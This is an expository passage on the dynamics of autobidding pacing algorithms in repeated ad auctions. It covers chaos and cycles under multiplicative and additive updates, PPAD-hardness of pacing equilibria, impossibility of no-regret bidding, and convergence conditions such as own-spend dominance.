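The exact thresholds come from biology. In 1954 Bill Ricker proposed a model of fish stocks in which a population of N in one generation becomes

N(next) = N × exp(r(1 − N/K))

in the next. Here r is the growth rate and K is the number of fish that the environment can sustain. Replacing K with v and r with ηv gives the bidding formula, as Anagnostides and colleagues point out. A large stock leaves few survivors because of overcrowding, and high bids lead to low ones because of losses.

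May (1975), in *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations*, worked out how the model behaves as r grows. Dividing his thresholds by 2 gives the step sizes for v = 2:

| Behaviour | Growth rate r, or ηv | Step size η for v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settles from any start | Below 2 | Below 1 |
| Two-step loop | 2 to 2.526 | 1 to 1.263 |
| Four-step loop | 2.526 to 2.656 | 1.263 to 1.328 |
| Loops of 8, 16, 32 and more steps | 2.656 to 2.692 | 1.328 to 1.346 |
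| Chaotic range | Above 2.692 | Above 1.346 |
| Three-step loops exist | From 3.102 | From 1.551 |

May also shows that, from any starting value, the largest value that can recur is exp(e^(r−1) − r) times the smallest. At η = 1.5 the multiplier eventually stays between 0.06 and 4.93, an 80-fold range, and at η = ln 5 the range is almost 400-fold.

A market in the chaotic range can still look regular. May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, cautions that even there a single stable loop can attract almost every starting point, so that irregular paths arise only from a set of starting points with zero probability. In the bidding market at η = 1.56, for example, the loop 0.63 → 5.34 → 0.03 → 0.63 is stable, since a small disturbance shrinks about ninefold each time around. The Li–Yorke theorem applies at this step size, yet an observer would almost certainly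 see the bids repeat every three rounds. Such loops are stable only over narrow ranges of step size, and May expects that in practice the paths will usually look random because they can take a very long time to reach the loop. Anagnostides and colleagues also apply a stronger result about the Ricker model, which gives sensitivity to initial conditions on an attracting set for some step sizes.

### How fragile the chaos is

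All of this assumes that both bidders start with exactly the same multiplier. For any step size, a small relative lead grows by a factor of 1 + ηm in each round, so it widens as it does in continuous time.

With starting multipliers of 1.01 and 1.00, the chaos ends quickly. At η = 1.5, after four updates, bidder 1 has a multiplier of 3.42 and bidder 2 has one of 1.46. Bidder 1 now wins both items, pays 4.37 for a value of 3, and cuts its multiplier to 0.44, which is too low to win anything. Bidder 2 then wins both items in every later round, paying a total of 1.31 each time. Bidder 1 buys nothing, so it has no slack and never changes its bids again. The rapid loss of symmetry is not artificial, but the final state is, because a real autobidder that won nothing would presumably raise its bids.

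Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that the Li–Yorke result is brittle because it requires the bidders to start with equal multipliers. The Ricker link requires this too, although they present it as free of the restriction. It uses the same market with every value divided by v, so each bidder's slack still depends on the other's multiplier.

The chaos also depends on multipliers below 1, which a value maximiser has no reason to use. Anagnostides and colleagues report that if bidders never go below 1, their multipliers settle into a stable two-step loop instead. For step sizes of 1 or more, this happens because the formula gives its largest output at m = 1/η, which is at most 1. Above 1, a higher multiplier therefore always leads to a lower or equal one after the update. Applying the update twice preserves the order of any two starting points, so every second multiplier moves in one direction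 and must converge. At v = 2 and η = 1.5, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 4.48.

This remedy works only if v is small enough. With v = 100 and η ≈ 0.032, ηv is the same as for v = 2 and η = ln 5, and every multiplier in the three-step loop is 50 times as large (51 → 247 → 2.2 → 51). None of them is below 1, so the floor does not affect the loop, and the Li–Yorke theorem still applies. This example requires a rather extreme market, though, in which each item is worth 100 times as much to one bidder as to the other.

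The floor also makes bidders overspend. In the loop between 1 and 4.48, each bidder pays 2.74 on average for an item worth 2, so it misses its return target by a wide margin. Without the floor, a very cheap round would follow each very expensive one. The floor stops the bid from falling that far, so the bidder never recovers what it overspent.

### The additive update in the same market

With the additive update and equal starts, the formula becomes

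m(next) = max(0, m + η(v − m))

As long as m stays positive, each additive update multiplies m − v by 1 − η. The bids settle for any step size below 2, whatever v is. At η = 1.5 and v = 2, where the multiplicative update is chaotic, the additive update gives 1, 2.5, 1.75, 2.125 and so on, halving the distance to v each time.

When η is above 2, the distance grows until the multiplier reaches its floor of zero. The multiplier then alternates between 0 and ηv, provided that each bidder still receives its preferred item when both bid zero. Anagnostides and colleagues find no chaos in their simulations of this case, and the argument about order rules it out at every step size. That argument covers η above 1 because a higher current multiplier then never leads to a higher next one.

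Comparing the two updates at the same η is a little unfair to the multiplicative one, because its steps are about v times as large near the equilibrium, where m is close to v. Both updates become unstable there under the same condition, when they correct an error by more than twice its size.

The additive update makes its largest increases when bids are lowest, but the multiplicative update changes bids by a percentage, so a very low multiplier takes time to recover even if the percentage is large. Under the multiplicative update, very low and very high multipliers therefore both lead to a low one in the next round, while a moderate multiplier leads to a high one. This folding of the range onto itself produces the chaos. The additive update does not fold the range in this market because the slack falls linearly as m rises.

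### Why average revenue can survive chaos

In the simulations by Anagnostides and colleagues with v = 2, revenue in single rounds becomes erratic at η = 1.5, but average revenue still approaches 4, the same as at equilibrium. They report this as an empirical finding. It also follows from the earlier argument about average slack. Each update changes ln m by η times the slack, which here is v − m. Over T rounds, every logarithm except the first and the last cancels, which leaves

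average m = v − (ln m(T) − ln m(0)) / (ηT)

The multiplier stays between fixed positive bounds, so the last term shrinks to zero and the average price tends to v. Two items sell at the same price in each round, so average revenue tends to 2v, or 4 when v = 2. Prices in the exact loops fit this result, since 1 and 3 average 2, as do 1.021, 4.935 and 0.044. The total value won is also 4 in every round, because the same bidder always wins the same item. The seller loses nothing on average, though its revenue in a single round can range from about 0.12 to 9.85.

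May used the same cancellation to show that the average fish population stays at K. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) combines the same two findings for drivers who choose between routes by a multiplicative rule. It proves that the traffic flows are Li–Yorke chaotic, but that their averages converge to equilibrium.

The blockchain Ethereum offers a test of how well such averages hold in a live market. It charges a base fee for transactions and adjusts it after each block, raising it if the block was larger than a target size and lowering it if smaller. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the fee stabilises or becomes chaotic depending on the strength of this adjustment. In *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues then used the cancelling logarithms to prove that an exponential update meets the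 target block size exactly on average, even if the fee never settles.

Ethereum, however, uses an approximation that takes less computation. It multiplies the fee by 1 + 0.125 × error, where the error is the relative deviation from the target size. Because ln(1 + x) is less than x for any x other than zero, blocks exceed the target on average whenever the fee does not settle. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the excess is at most about 6.3%. They measured an excess of 2.9% before Ethereum changed how it creates blocks in 2022, and 2.0% afterwards.

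These results determine the average error, but the effect on revenue depends on the market. In the two-bidder market the error is v − m, so an average error of zero also determines the average price. If the error depends on the price in a more complicated way, the average price and the value won can both change.

### A market where chaos does cost value

Anagnostides and colleagues give an example of this with only one bidder, which uses the additive update. It bids on many small items, each worth 1 per unit, with reserve prices spread evenly from zero upwards. At a multiplier of m, it wins every item with a reserve price up to m, gains a value of m and pays m²/2, so its slack is m − m²/2. At the equilibrium, m = 2, it pays 2 for a value of 2.

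The update is

m(next) = m + η(m − m²/2)

with a floor at zero. Writing x for ηm / (2(1 + η)) turns it into

x(next) = (1 + η) × x(1 − x)

This update is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The multiplier settles when the step size η is below 2 and alternates between two values up to about 2.45. According to May's thresholds, the chaotic range begins at 2.57 and cycles of three values appear at 2.83. Above 3, the update can push the multiplier to zero. The bidder then wins nothing, has no slack and never bids again.

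At η = 3, the update simplifies to 4m − 1.5m², and a start at 1 gives 2.5, 0.63, 1.91, 2.16, 1.64, 2.53 and so on. The average can be found without simulating. As long as m stays bounded and does not hit the floor, its changes must average zero, so the average of m equals the average of m²/2. In other words, the bidder exactly meets its return target. Let A be the average multiplier and V its variance. The average of m² is A² + V, so

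A = (A² + V)/2, which gives A = 1 + √(1 − V)

for averages of at least 1. A is also the average value won and the average revenue. Without any movement V is zero and A is 2, and A falls as the variance rises. Payments grow with the square of the multiplier, so the extra items that the bidder buys at high multipliers cost it more than it saves by skipping items at low ones. To meet its target, it has to end up with less value overall.

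For η = 3 the variance is known exactly. If x is written as sin²θ, the update doubles the angle θ, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). For almost every starting point, repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, so x has average 1/2 and variance 1/8. Since m is 8x/3, the average multiplier is 4/3 and its variance is 8/9, which matches the formula because 1 + √(1 − 8/9) = 4/3. Both the bidder and the seller get a third less than at equilibrium.

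The welfare and revenue plots by Anagnostides and colleagues fit this calculation. At η = 1.5 both averages converge to 2. At η = 2.2 they come close to 2 but don't reach it. The two-step loop at this step size, between 1.49 and 2.33, has an exact average of 1.91. Anagnostides and colleagues describe both averages at η = 3 as highly suboptimal.

The formula 4m − 1.5m² also describes the two-bidder market with v = 2 and η = 1.5 if the bidders replace the exponential with an approximation like Ethereum's, m × (1 + η × error). The average price then falls from 2 to 4/3, and average revenue from 4 to 8/3. The exponential form of the update therefore keeps average revenue at 4 in that market.

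### Which effects come from the update and which from the step size

The last case to compare is a single bidder with a multiplicative update. Anagnostides and colleagues find a three-step loop, which implies Li–Yorke chaos, at η = 1.8 but not at η = 1.2. The logarithms cancel here too, so the average slack is again zero, and the formula relating value to variance still holds. The table below assumes that v = 2 and that the two bidders start from the same point.

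| Market and update | Settles for η below | At larger steps | Average revenue once bids no longer settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, multiplicative | 1 | Loops, then chaos | 4, as at equilibrium |
| Two bidders, multiplicative with a floor at 1 | 1 | Two-step loop | 4 up to η = ln 3, then 1 + e^η |
| Two bidders, additive | 2 | Two-step loop | 2η |
| One bidder, additive | 2 | Loops, then chaos | Below 2, and 4/3 at η = 3 |
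| One bidder, multiplicative | 1 | Loops, then chaos | Below 2 |

Multiplicative updates are neither necessary nor sufficient for chaos. But because their steps grow with the bids, the highest stable step size depends on how high the bids are. If v rises from 2 to 10 in the two-bidder market, the highest stable step size falls from 1 to 0.2 under the multiplicative update and stays at 2 under the additive one. An autobidder that was stable when its multiplier was close to 1 can therefore become unstable when competition pushes the multiplier up. If a bidder's budget holds its multiplier below 1, the multiplicative update instead takes smaller steps than the additive one, which makes instability less likely.

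In every row, bids become unstable because the steps are too large, and smaller steps would prevent this. The more strongly slack responds to the multiplier, the smaller the steps must be. If the single bidder faced ten times as many items at every price, its slack would be ten times as large, and the additive update would become unstable at 0.2 instead of 2. The same happens if a bidder adds up its slack over ten rounds before each update without reducing η. A strong response of slack to a bidder's own multiplier helps bids settle when steps are very small, but it also makes overshooting easier when steps are larger.

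The step sizes in the two-bidder market look implausibly large for commercial software. At the edge of stability, a bidder that won its item for almost nothing would raise its bids more than sevenfold in one round, and at η = ln 5 it would raise them 25-fold. But much smaller steps can also prevent settling. Ethereum's rule never changes the fee by more than 12.5% at a time, yet in simulations by Leonardos and colleagues in which users' valuations lay close together, the fee settled only when that limit was below about 8%. An advertiser competing for many impressions at similar prices faces the same kind of steep response and may need similarly small steps.

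## Hardness proofs: why no fast method settles every market

Smaller steps stop a bidder from overshooting, but three bidders can still cycle even in the limit of very small steps. These cycles arise under particular feedback rules, so a cleverer rule might avoid them, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any rule works quickly in every market. A rule that brought every second-price market close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

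### Problems whose solution certainly exists

Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Many well-known hard problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, but in equilibrium problems a theorem guarantees that one does, and the difficulty is finding it.

PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is a class of such problems. Its basic problem concerns a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one out. The solver starts at a point with a link out and none in, and must find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, since a path that starts there cannot loop back on itself. But a short description can define a network with 2^100 points, and following the links one by one could take longer than the age of the universe.

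A problem is in PPAD if a fast translation turns it into the End-of-the-Line problem. It is PPAD-hard if fast translations turn every problem in PPAD into it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, note that decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for it and more recent results derive its hardness from cryptographic assumptions.

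Hardness results apply to learning because a feedback rule is itself a method of computation. Anyone can simulate a market in which bidders follow the rule and read off their final multipliers. If the multipliers always came close to a pacing equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem, and so for every problem in PPAD. The argument covers every rule that is quick to compute, including one that a platform runs centrally for all bidders. Bids might still settle in every market rather than cycle, but the number of rounds needed in the worst case would then grow faster than any fixed power of the market's size.

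### From existence to hardness for budgets

A market can have several pacing equilibria with quite different outcomes. Suppose bidder 1 values two items at $100 and $10, bidder 2 values them at $10 and $100, and each has a budget of $5.50. With both multipliers at 0.55, each bidder wins its preferred item for $5.50. But multipliers of 1 for bidder 1 and 0.1 for bidder 2 also form an equilibrium. Both bid $10 on the second item. Bidder 2 takes 55% of it for $5.50, and bidder 1 takes the rest for $4.50 and pays $1 for the first item. Revenue is $11 in both equilibria, but the total value won is $200 in the first and $159.50 in the second.

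Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare or the highest revenue is NP-hard, so a fast method for either would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. They also searched several families of random markets and very rarely found more than one equilibrium, so choosing among equilibria may seldom be the real difficulty. They left open how hard it is to find any equilibrium at all, but conjectured that this problem is PPAD-complete.

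Chen and colleagues proved the conjecture. In a second-price auction, a bidder that always wins an item pays a price set by its rival's multiplier. This dependence drives the cycles, and the proof uses it too. With enough such items, a market's budgets can reproduce the payoffs of any two-player game from a class whose equilibria are already known to be PPAD-hard to find, and every equilibrium of the market yields an equilibrium of the game.

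In 2007 Christian Borgs and colleagues proved that a simple budget rule with small random perturbations converges quickly in first-price auctions. They conjectured the same for second-price auctions and had experiments to support it. The hardness result of Chen and colleagues shows that this conjecture is false unless PPAD-hard problems have fast algorithms.

### Even rough equilibria are hard to find

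A learning rule rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so it matters how much error the proofs allow. Chen and colleagues allow an error of 1/n^c, for n bidders and any fixed c above zero, so the allowed error shrinks as the market grows. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Chen and Li, 2025) allows a constant error. A bidder may scale down its bids as long as it spends at least a share 1 − γ of its budget. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any γ below 1/3, even if no bidder wants more than four items.

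Their proof builds logic gates out of bidders with budgets, much as Paes Leme and colleagues did with return targets. A multiplier of 1 stands for "true" and 1/2 for "false". A NOT gate needs an input bidder, an output bidder with a budget of $100.70, and a very rich third bidder:

| Item | Value to output bidder | Value to its only rival |
|---|---|---|
| Large item | $200 | $100 (rich bidder) |
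| Signal item | $1,000 | $1 (input bidder) |

The rich bidder always bids its full $100. If the output bidder's multiplier were below 1/2, it would lose the large item and leave most of its budget unspent, which an equilibrium does not allow. Its multiplier is therefore at least 1/2, and it wins the signal item at a price equal to the input bidder's multiplier. If the input bidder's multiplier is 1/2, the output bidder pays $100.50 for both items and has money left, so its own multiplier must be 1. If the input bidder's multiplier is 1, both items would cost $101, which is more than the output bidder's budget. Its multiplier must then be exactly 1/2, so that it ties on the large item and buys only 99.7% of it.

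When three of these gates form a ring, no assignment of true and false is consistent, but the market still has an equilibrium in which all three multipliers are 0.7 and each output bidder pays exactly $100.70. If the bidders use the additive update in very small steps, each multiplier changes at a rate of 0.7 minus the previous bidder's multiplier. The earlier three-bidder ring with return targets has the same equations, so the bids spiral away from the market's only equilibrium.

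The circuits in the hardness proof allow a third value between true and false, so a consistent state always exists. An additional kind of gate copies its input to two outputs and forces at least one of them to be true or false, which prevents the bidders from all taking an intermediate value. Finding a consistent state of such a circuit is PPAD-complete.

Liu (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, shows that finding an approximate pacing equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for every constant error below the limit of 1. At an error of 0.99, a bidder could scale down its bids, spend only 2% of its budget and still count as in equilibrium, yet finding such a state is still hard. Liu proves the same threshold for throttling, where a bidder keeps its bids unchanged but enters only a random share of the auctions.

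Shimizu (2026) notes in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that under first-price payments, pacing equilibria have unique multipliers and a fast algorithm finds them. In these equilibria, bidders stay within their budgets and do not scale down their bids needlessly, but their multipliers need not be the most profitable ones. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, study profit maximisers without budgets and do require each multiplier to be the most profitable one. A market with two bidders and two items may then have no equilibrium in fixed multipliers. Deciding whether a given market has one is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

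### Return targets make the exact problem harder

Li and Tang (2022) proved in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that finding an approximate equilibrium among value maximisers with return targets is PPAD-hard for some constant errors. They also encode a circuit, using a single kind of gate that sums at most three inputs and outputs 0 if the sum is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) also proves PPAD-hardness for advertisers with a target cost per acquisition, which is a return target stated as a price.

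A market with budgets always has an equilibrium in rational numbers if its values and budgets are rational. A market with return targets can have only equilibria with an irrational multiplier. This is because a budget constraint depends only on spending, whereas a return target also depends on the share of an item bought, which is spending divided by price. Huang, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, and Shimizu both prove that finding an exact equilibrium with return targets is complete for FIXP, a class that also contains exact Nash equilibrium for three players. Huang and colleagues show that this holds even if no item has more than two interested bidders and no bidder wants more than four items. Results on approximation matter more for learning rules, which can only approach an equilibrium.

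A platform might also hope to steer its autobidders towards a good equilibrium. Every equilibrium with return targets yields at least half of the best possible liquid welfare. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, prove that finding an equilibrium within any constant factor below 2 of the best one is NP-hard, so no fast method can improve on what an arbitrary equilibrium already guarantees. For revenue, no fast method can guarantee even a factor that grows slowly with the size of the market. Finding some equilibrium is trivial in the markets they construct, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring a good one.

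The problem remains hard even if bids need not settle. Among sequences of second-price outcomes in which all bidders meet their return targets on average, finding one whose revenue is within a factor of about 1.58 of the highest possible is still NP-hard. The same is true for welfare with a factor of about 1.23, under the mild condition that a bidder that persistently beats its return target by a wide margin raises its average multiplier unless it is already at its maximum. A platform therefore cannot avoid the problem by letting bids move and optimising over the whole sequence.

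### Can all bidders at least have low regret?

An advertiser may not mind if its bids never settle, as long as it gets nearly the best result it could have had. In ordinary repeated games, each player can run an algorithm that guarantees vanishing regret whatever the others do. All players can therefore have low regret at once, even though Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

That reasoning fails with budgets, because no algorithm guarantees a budgeted bidder vanishing regret against arbitrary rivals. Gaitonde and colleagues left open whether all bidders could still achieve this when they learn together. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) show in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that they cannot, whether they are profit maximisers with budgets or value maximisers with return targets.

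In their model, n bidders meet in T second-price auctions. The bidders' values for an item may be correlated, but they are drawn anew from the same distribution in each auction. Each bidder chooses its multiplier before it sees its value. Its benchmark is the best set of items it could have bought within its constraint at the prices its rivals set. A constant multiplier matches this demanding benchmark to within the value of a single item.

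The theorem covers every bidding method that runs in polynomial time, including methods that coordinate all the multipliers centrally. Take any ε between 0 and 1, and any polynomial rule, at least linear in n, for how the number of auctions T grows with n. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve PPAD-hard problems, there are arbitrarily large markets in which at least one bidder has

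expected regret > T / (C × n^ε) or expected constraint violation > T / (C × n^ε)

where C is a constant. With ε = 0.01 and a million bidders, n^ε is only about 1.15, so the bound is almost proportional to the number of auctions.

### Why moving bids cost a bidder value

The proof starts from an identity for a single bidder. For a bidder with a budget, let ρ be its planned spend per auction and c_t its actual spend in auction t. Instead of the multiplier m_t, it is easier to work with the dual variable μ_t = 1/m_t − 1, which acts as a surcharge on every dollar spent. If the bidder's value in auction t is v_t and the highest rival bid is d_t, define

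D_t(μ) = ρμ + max(0, v_t − (1 + μ)d_t)

This is the bidder's profit when it pays the surcharge μ on its spending and gets back the surcharge on its planned spend. Let μ* be the constant value that minimises the sum of D_t over all auctions. Yang and colleagues prove that

regret = Σ [D_t(μ*) − D_t(μ_t) − (ρ − c_t)(μ* − μ_t)] + μ* × (unspent budget) − Δ

where Δ lies between zero and the highest possible value of one item.

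The term in square brackets has a simple geometric meaning. The slope of D_t at μ_t is ρ − c_t, so the bracket measures how far the curve lies above its tangent by the time it reaches μ*. The curve bends upwards, so this distance is never negative. If the curvature is at least σ everywhere, the distance is at least (σ/2)(μ_t − μ*)². Squared distances add up to the least when measured from the average, which gives

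regret ≥ (σ/2) × Σ (μ_t − average μ)² + μ* × (unspent budget) − Δ

A bidder that stays within its budget therefore has high regret whenever its dual variable varies a lot and σ is not too small.

As a numerical check, suppose each auction offers many small items that are worth $1 in total to the bidder, at prices spread evenly between zero and their full value. With a multiplier of m, the bidder wins items worth m dollars and pays m²/2 dollars. Its budget is 20 cents per auction. If it alternates between multipliers of 0.4 and 0.8, it spends 8 and 32 cents, for an average of 20 cents, and wins an average of 60 cents of value. A constant multiplier of 0.632 also costs 20 cents but wins 63.2 cents of value, so alternating loses 3.2 cents per auction. The dual variable alternates between 1.5 and 0.25 and the curvature is at least 0.064, so the bound guarantees a loss of at least 1.25 cents.

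By the same calculation, a player in an ordinary game need not lose by changing actions, because its benchmark is one fixed action, which it can beat by switching at the right moments. A budgeted bidder cannot beat its benchmark, the best set of items it can afford, so its gains in some auctions never make up for what it loses by changing its bids.

With return targets, the dual variable is 1/(m − 1), slack takes the place of unspent budget, and the identity has the same form.

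### How low regret would reveal an equilibrium

Suppose now that every bidder had low regret and almost kept to its budget. By the inequality, every dual variable would have to stay close to its average in most auctions. Any bidder that scaled its bids down noticeably would also have to spend nearly all its budget, or the term for unspent budget would be large. These are almost the conditions of a pacing equilibrium, and Yang and colleagues extract one as follows:

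1. Average each bidder's dual variable over all auctions and convert the result back into a multiplier.
2. Find the few auctions in which some bidder's dual variable was far from its average, and reassign those items to the highest bidder under the new multipliers.
3. For each kind of item, let each bidder's share be the fraction of the time that it won such an item.

The last step splits tied items, as an equilibrium often requires. The result is a pacing equilibrium up to a constant error, and Liu proved that such an equilibrium is hard to find. A fast bidding method that gave every bidder low regret would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

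The inequality requires curvature, which is absent from markets with a limited number of fixed values, like those in the earlier hardness proofs. Yang and colleagues therefore mix in a small share of auctions where two randomly chosen bidders have values spread evenly over a range. This gives every bidder's curve some curvature but barely changes what anyone spends, so the market remains hard. In the proof, bidders initially compete for an exact cross-section of items in each round. Replacing this with random arrivals adds an error of roughly √T, which is too small to matter over many auctions.

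The proof needs extra steps for bidders with return targets because their multipliers have no natural upper limit. It discards a small fraction of rounds, caps the multipliers in the remaining rounds and shows that the cap does not change who wins the items that encode the circuit.

### Three bidders whose losses keep growing

Yang and colleagues used simulations to identify a particular market where a particular algorithm fails, which the theorem does not do. They simulated the three-bidder ring of Paes Leme and colleagues, in which each bidder sets the price that the next one pays, with random values in narrow ranges around 2/3 and 1/3.

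In the first simulation with budgets, each pacing multiplier changed continuously at a rate equal to planned minus actual spend. The multipliers approached a stable cycle from three different starting points, and every bidder's regret kept growing. The earlier simulations had only return targets as constraints, so cycling can occur with budgets too.

They then ran mirror descent in discrete rounds, applying the additive and multiplicative updates to the dual variable μ instead of the multiplier. They reversed the sign of the error because a higher μ means lower bids. With a fixed step size, the bids kept oscillating under both updates.

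They also set the step size in proportion to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, so longer runs used smaller steps. This choice guarantees low regret for a single bidder in a stationary environment. With three bidders learning together, each bidder's regret still grew linearly in T. Smaller steps slow the cycle but do not shrink it. Over T rounds, bids still travel a distance proportional to √T around the loop, so a longer run contains more full cycles and the average loss per round stays about the same.

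Yang and colleagues repeated all of these simulations with return targets and found the same cycles and linear growth. A bidder on such a cycle can meet its target on average, as the earlier integral shows, and still win less value than it would have won with a constant multiplier at the same prices.

### How much the impossibility result covers

The simulations are better evidence of practical losses than the theorem is. The constants in the proof for budgets make C larger than 10^44,000, so the minimum loss it proves per auction is too small to measure. Even with such a large C, the theorem refutes a general guarantee of vanishing regret, but it does not estimate how much an advertiser would lose.

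The very weak dependence on n also comes partly from the construction. The hard part of the market has s bidders, and the proof adds bystanders, who compete only with one another, until there are at least s^9 bidders in all. If the hard part had ten bidders, the whole market would have at least a billion. The smaller ε is, the more bystanders the proof needs. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one bidder does badly.

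Yang and colleagues describe regret as growing linearly in the number of auctions, T, but their theorem compares ever larger markets, with T tied to n by a polynomial. In a single market that runs for long enough, the bidders could spend an exponential number of auctions searching for an equilibrium by brute force and then stay there. No real platform would do this, and the three-bidder simulations show that running standard feedback rules for longer does not find the equilibrium, even in a tiny market.

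All the PPAD results rest on the unproven assumption that no fast algorithm solves every PPAD problem. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, PPAD problems would have fast algorithms too. Few computer scientists expect it to be false. If it were, the hardness results would no longer rule out a fast method, but the cycles in the simulations would remain.

The link between variance and regret requires D_t to be curved, but it does not rely on complexity theory. With only a few items, D_t consists of straight segments, so σ is zero and the inequality does not limit how much the multiplier moves. In the earlier four-item example, the multiplier could drift without adding regret as long as no item changed hands. An advertiser that competes for many impressions at closely spaced prices is nearer to the smooth case, so a platform could treat large swings in that advertiser's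 multiplier as a warning sign of regret.

These proofs differ from live auctions mainly in the markets they use. They show hardness in the worst case, using markets built like circuits, in which each bidder's costs depend on a few carefully chosen rivals. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary competition for impressions has this structure. Shimizu lists fast algorithms for budgeted second-price markets in which either the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed, so the difficulty arises only when both grow. Pacing also provably settles under certain conditions on how spending responds to multipliers.

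## Proofs of convergence: the markets in which pacing settles

The known conditions for convergence concern how a bidder's spending changes when its rivals raise their bids. The bidder may lose impressions, which lowers its spending, or pay more for the impressions it still wins, which raises it. Pacing settles if the drop in spending from lost impressions is large enough relative to the rise from higher prices.

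### Two early proofs

*Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) studies advertisers that change their bids once a day. A bidder that ran out of money early cuts its pacing multiplier by a small fixed percentage. Any other bidder raises its multiplier by the same percentage, up to a maximum of 1. This multiplicative update uses only the sign of the error.

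Even two bidders can cycle under this rule. Suppose a keyword has 1,000 impressions a day, and each bidder values an impression at $1 and has a daily budget of $500. One bids 50 cents and the other slightly more. The higher bidder wins almost every impression, runs out of money just before the end of the day and cuts its bid, while the lower bidder raises its own. The next day they swap places, and the platform keeps earning about $500 a day although the budgets add up to $1,000. This happens under both first-price and second-price payments.

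Borgs and colleagues break the cycle by lowering each bid by a small random percentage, drawn separately for every bidder and search, before choosing the winner. Two bidders with nearly equal bids then share the impressions, so neither runs out of budget early. Both raise their bids until they pay almost $1 per impression, and revenue doubles.

They prove that, with these perturbations and small enough steps, bids in first-price auctions get close to an equilibrium. After some time, no bidder runs out of money much before the end of the day, and each bidder either spends nearly its whole budget or has a multiplier close to 1. As the perturbations and the permitted error shrink, prices approach those of the unique market equilibrium.

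The main step of the proof concerns the bidder that runs out of budget first today. Suppose it also ran out yesterday and therefore cut its bids by 1%. If all its rivals had cut theirs by 1% too, it would win the same impressions and spend 1% more slowly. A rival that cut its bids by less, or raised them, can only take impressions away, which slows the spending further. The earliest time anyone runs out therefore moves later each day. With 1% steps, that time moves from noon to midnight in at most about 70 days.

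In a second-price auction, a rival that raises its bids can also increase what this bidder pays. The argument therefore does not extend to the second-price conjecture, which the hardness proofs later undermined.

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, did prove convergence for second-price auctions, under an extra assumption. Each bidder uses the additive update described earlier, bidding v / (1 + μ) and raising μ when it spends more than planned. As Afiouni and Kroer describe the assumption, expected spending must be strongly monotone in the multipliers. In the standard form of this condition, there is a constant κ > 0 such that, for any two sets of values μ and μ′,

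Σ (μ_i − μ′_i) × (S_i(μ) − S_i(μ′)) ≤ −κ × Σ (μ_i − μ′_i)²

where S_i is bidder i's expected spending per auction. Roughly, bidders that scale their bids down must on balance spend less, even after all their rivals' changes.

This is enough for convergence when steps are very small. Each μ_i then changes at a rate equal to actual minus planned spending. If μ′ is the equilibrium, the left side of the inequality bounds the rate at which half the squared distance to equilibrium changes. That rate is at most −κ times the squared distance, so the distance shrinks exponentially.

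The assumption fails in the three-bidder ring, where each bidder's spending depends on the previous bidder's multiplier. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier and bidder 3 lowers its own by the same amount, bidder 1 spends less and bidder 3 spends the same amount.

Balseiro and Gur also show that in markets with many auctions and many competitors, a bidder gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even one that uses complete information about the market. But their convergence result does not establish which kinds of competition make spending monotone.

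### Own-spend dominance

Afiouni and Kroer give a condition for convergence that can be checked directly from the competition between bidders. They study second-price auctions with budgets in a fluid model, where each impression is a negligible part of the market and ties have no effect. They measure bids by the log multiplier, ln m, so a change of 0.01 in ln m changes bids by about 1%.

Let S_i be bidder i's spending, J_ii its response to the bidder's own log multiplier, and J_ik its response to the log multiplier of rival k. Own-spend dominance holds for bidder i if

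J_ii > Σ |J_ik|, summed over all rivals k

In other words, the bidder's spending must respond more to its own log multiplier than to all its rivals' combined.

A rival's bid affects a bidder's spending in two ways. The price effect, P_ik, is what bidder i spends on impressions where k has the second-highest bid. If k bids 1% more, those impressions cost 1% more. The displacement effect, D_ik, is the reduction in i's spending because k overtakes i on impressions that i had barely won. The net response is J_ik = P_ik − D_ik.

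The bidder's own multiplier does not affect the price of impressions it already wins. Raising the multiplier increases spending only because the bidder then wins impressions it had narrowly lost. Near a tie, either bidder can win the impression by bidding slightly more, and would pay about the same price, so J_ii is the sum of the displacement effects D_ik over all rivals.

Suppose a bidder spends $100, of which $60 goes on impressions priced by rival A and $40 on impressions priced by rival B. The table gives its change in spending when one bidder at a time raises its bids by 1%:

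| Who bids 1% more | Change in price of impressions kept | Change from impressions won or lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | +60 cents | −45 cents | +15 cents |
| Rival B | +40 cents | −50 cents | −10 cents |
| The bidder itself | 0 | +95 cents | +95 cents |

The bidder's own effect of 95 cents exceeds the rivals' combined effect of 25 cents, so own-spend dominance holds.

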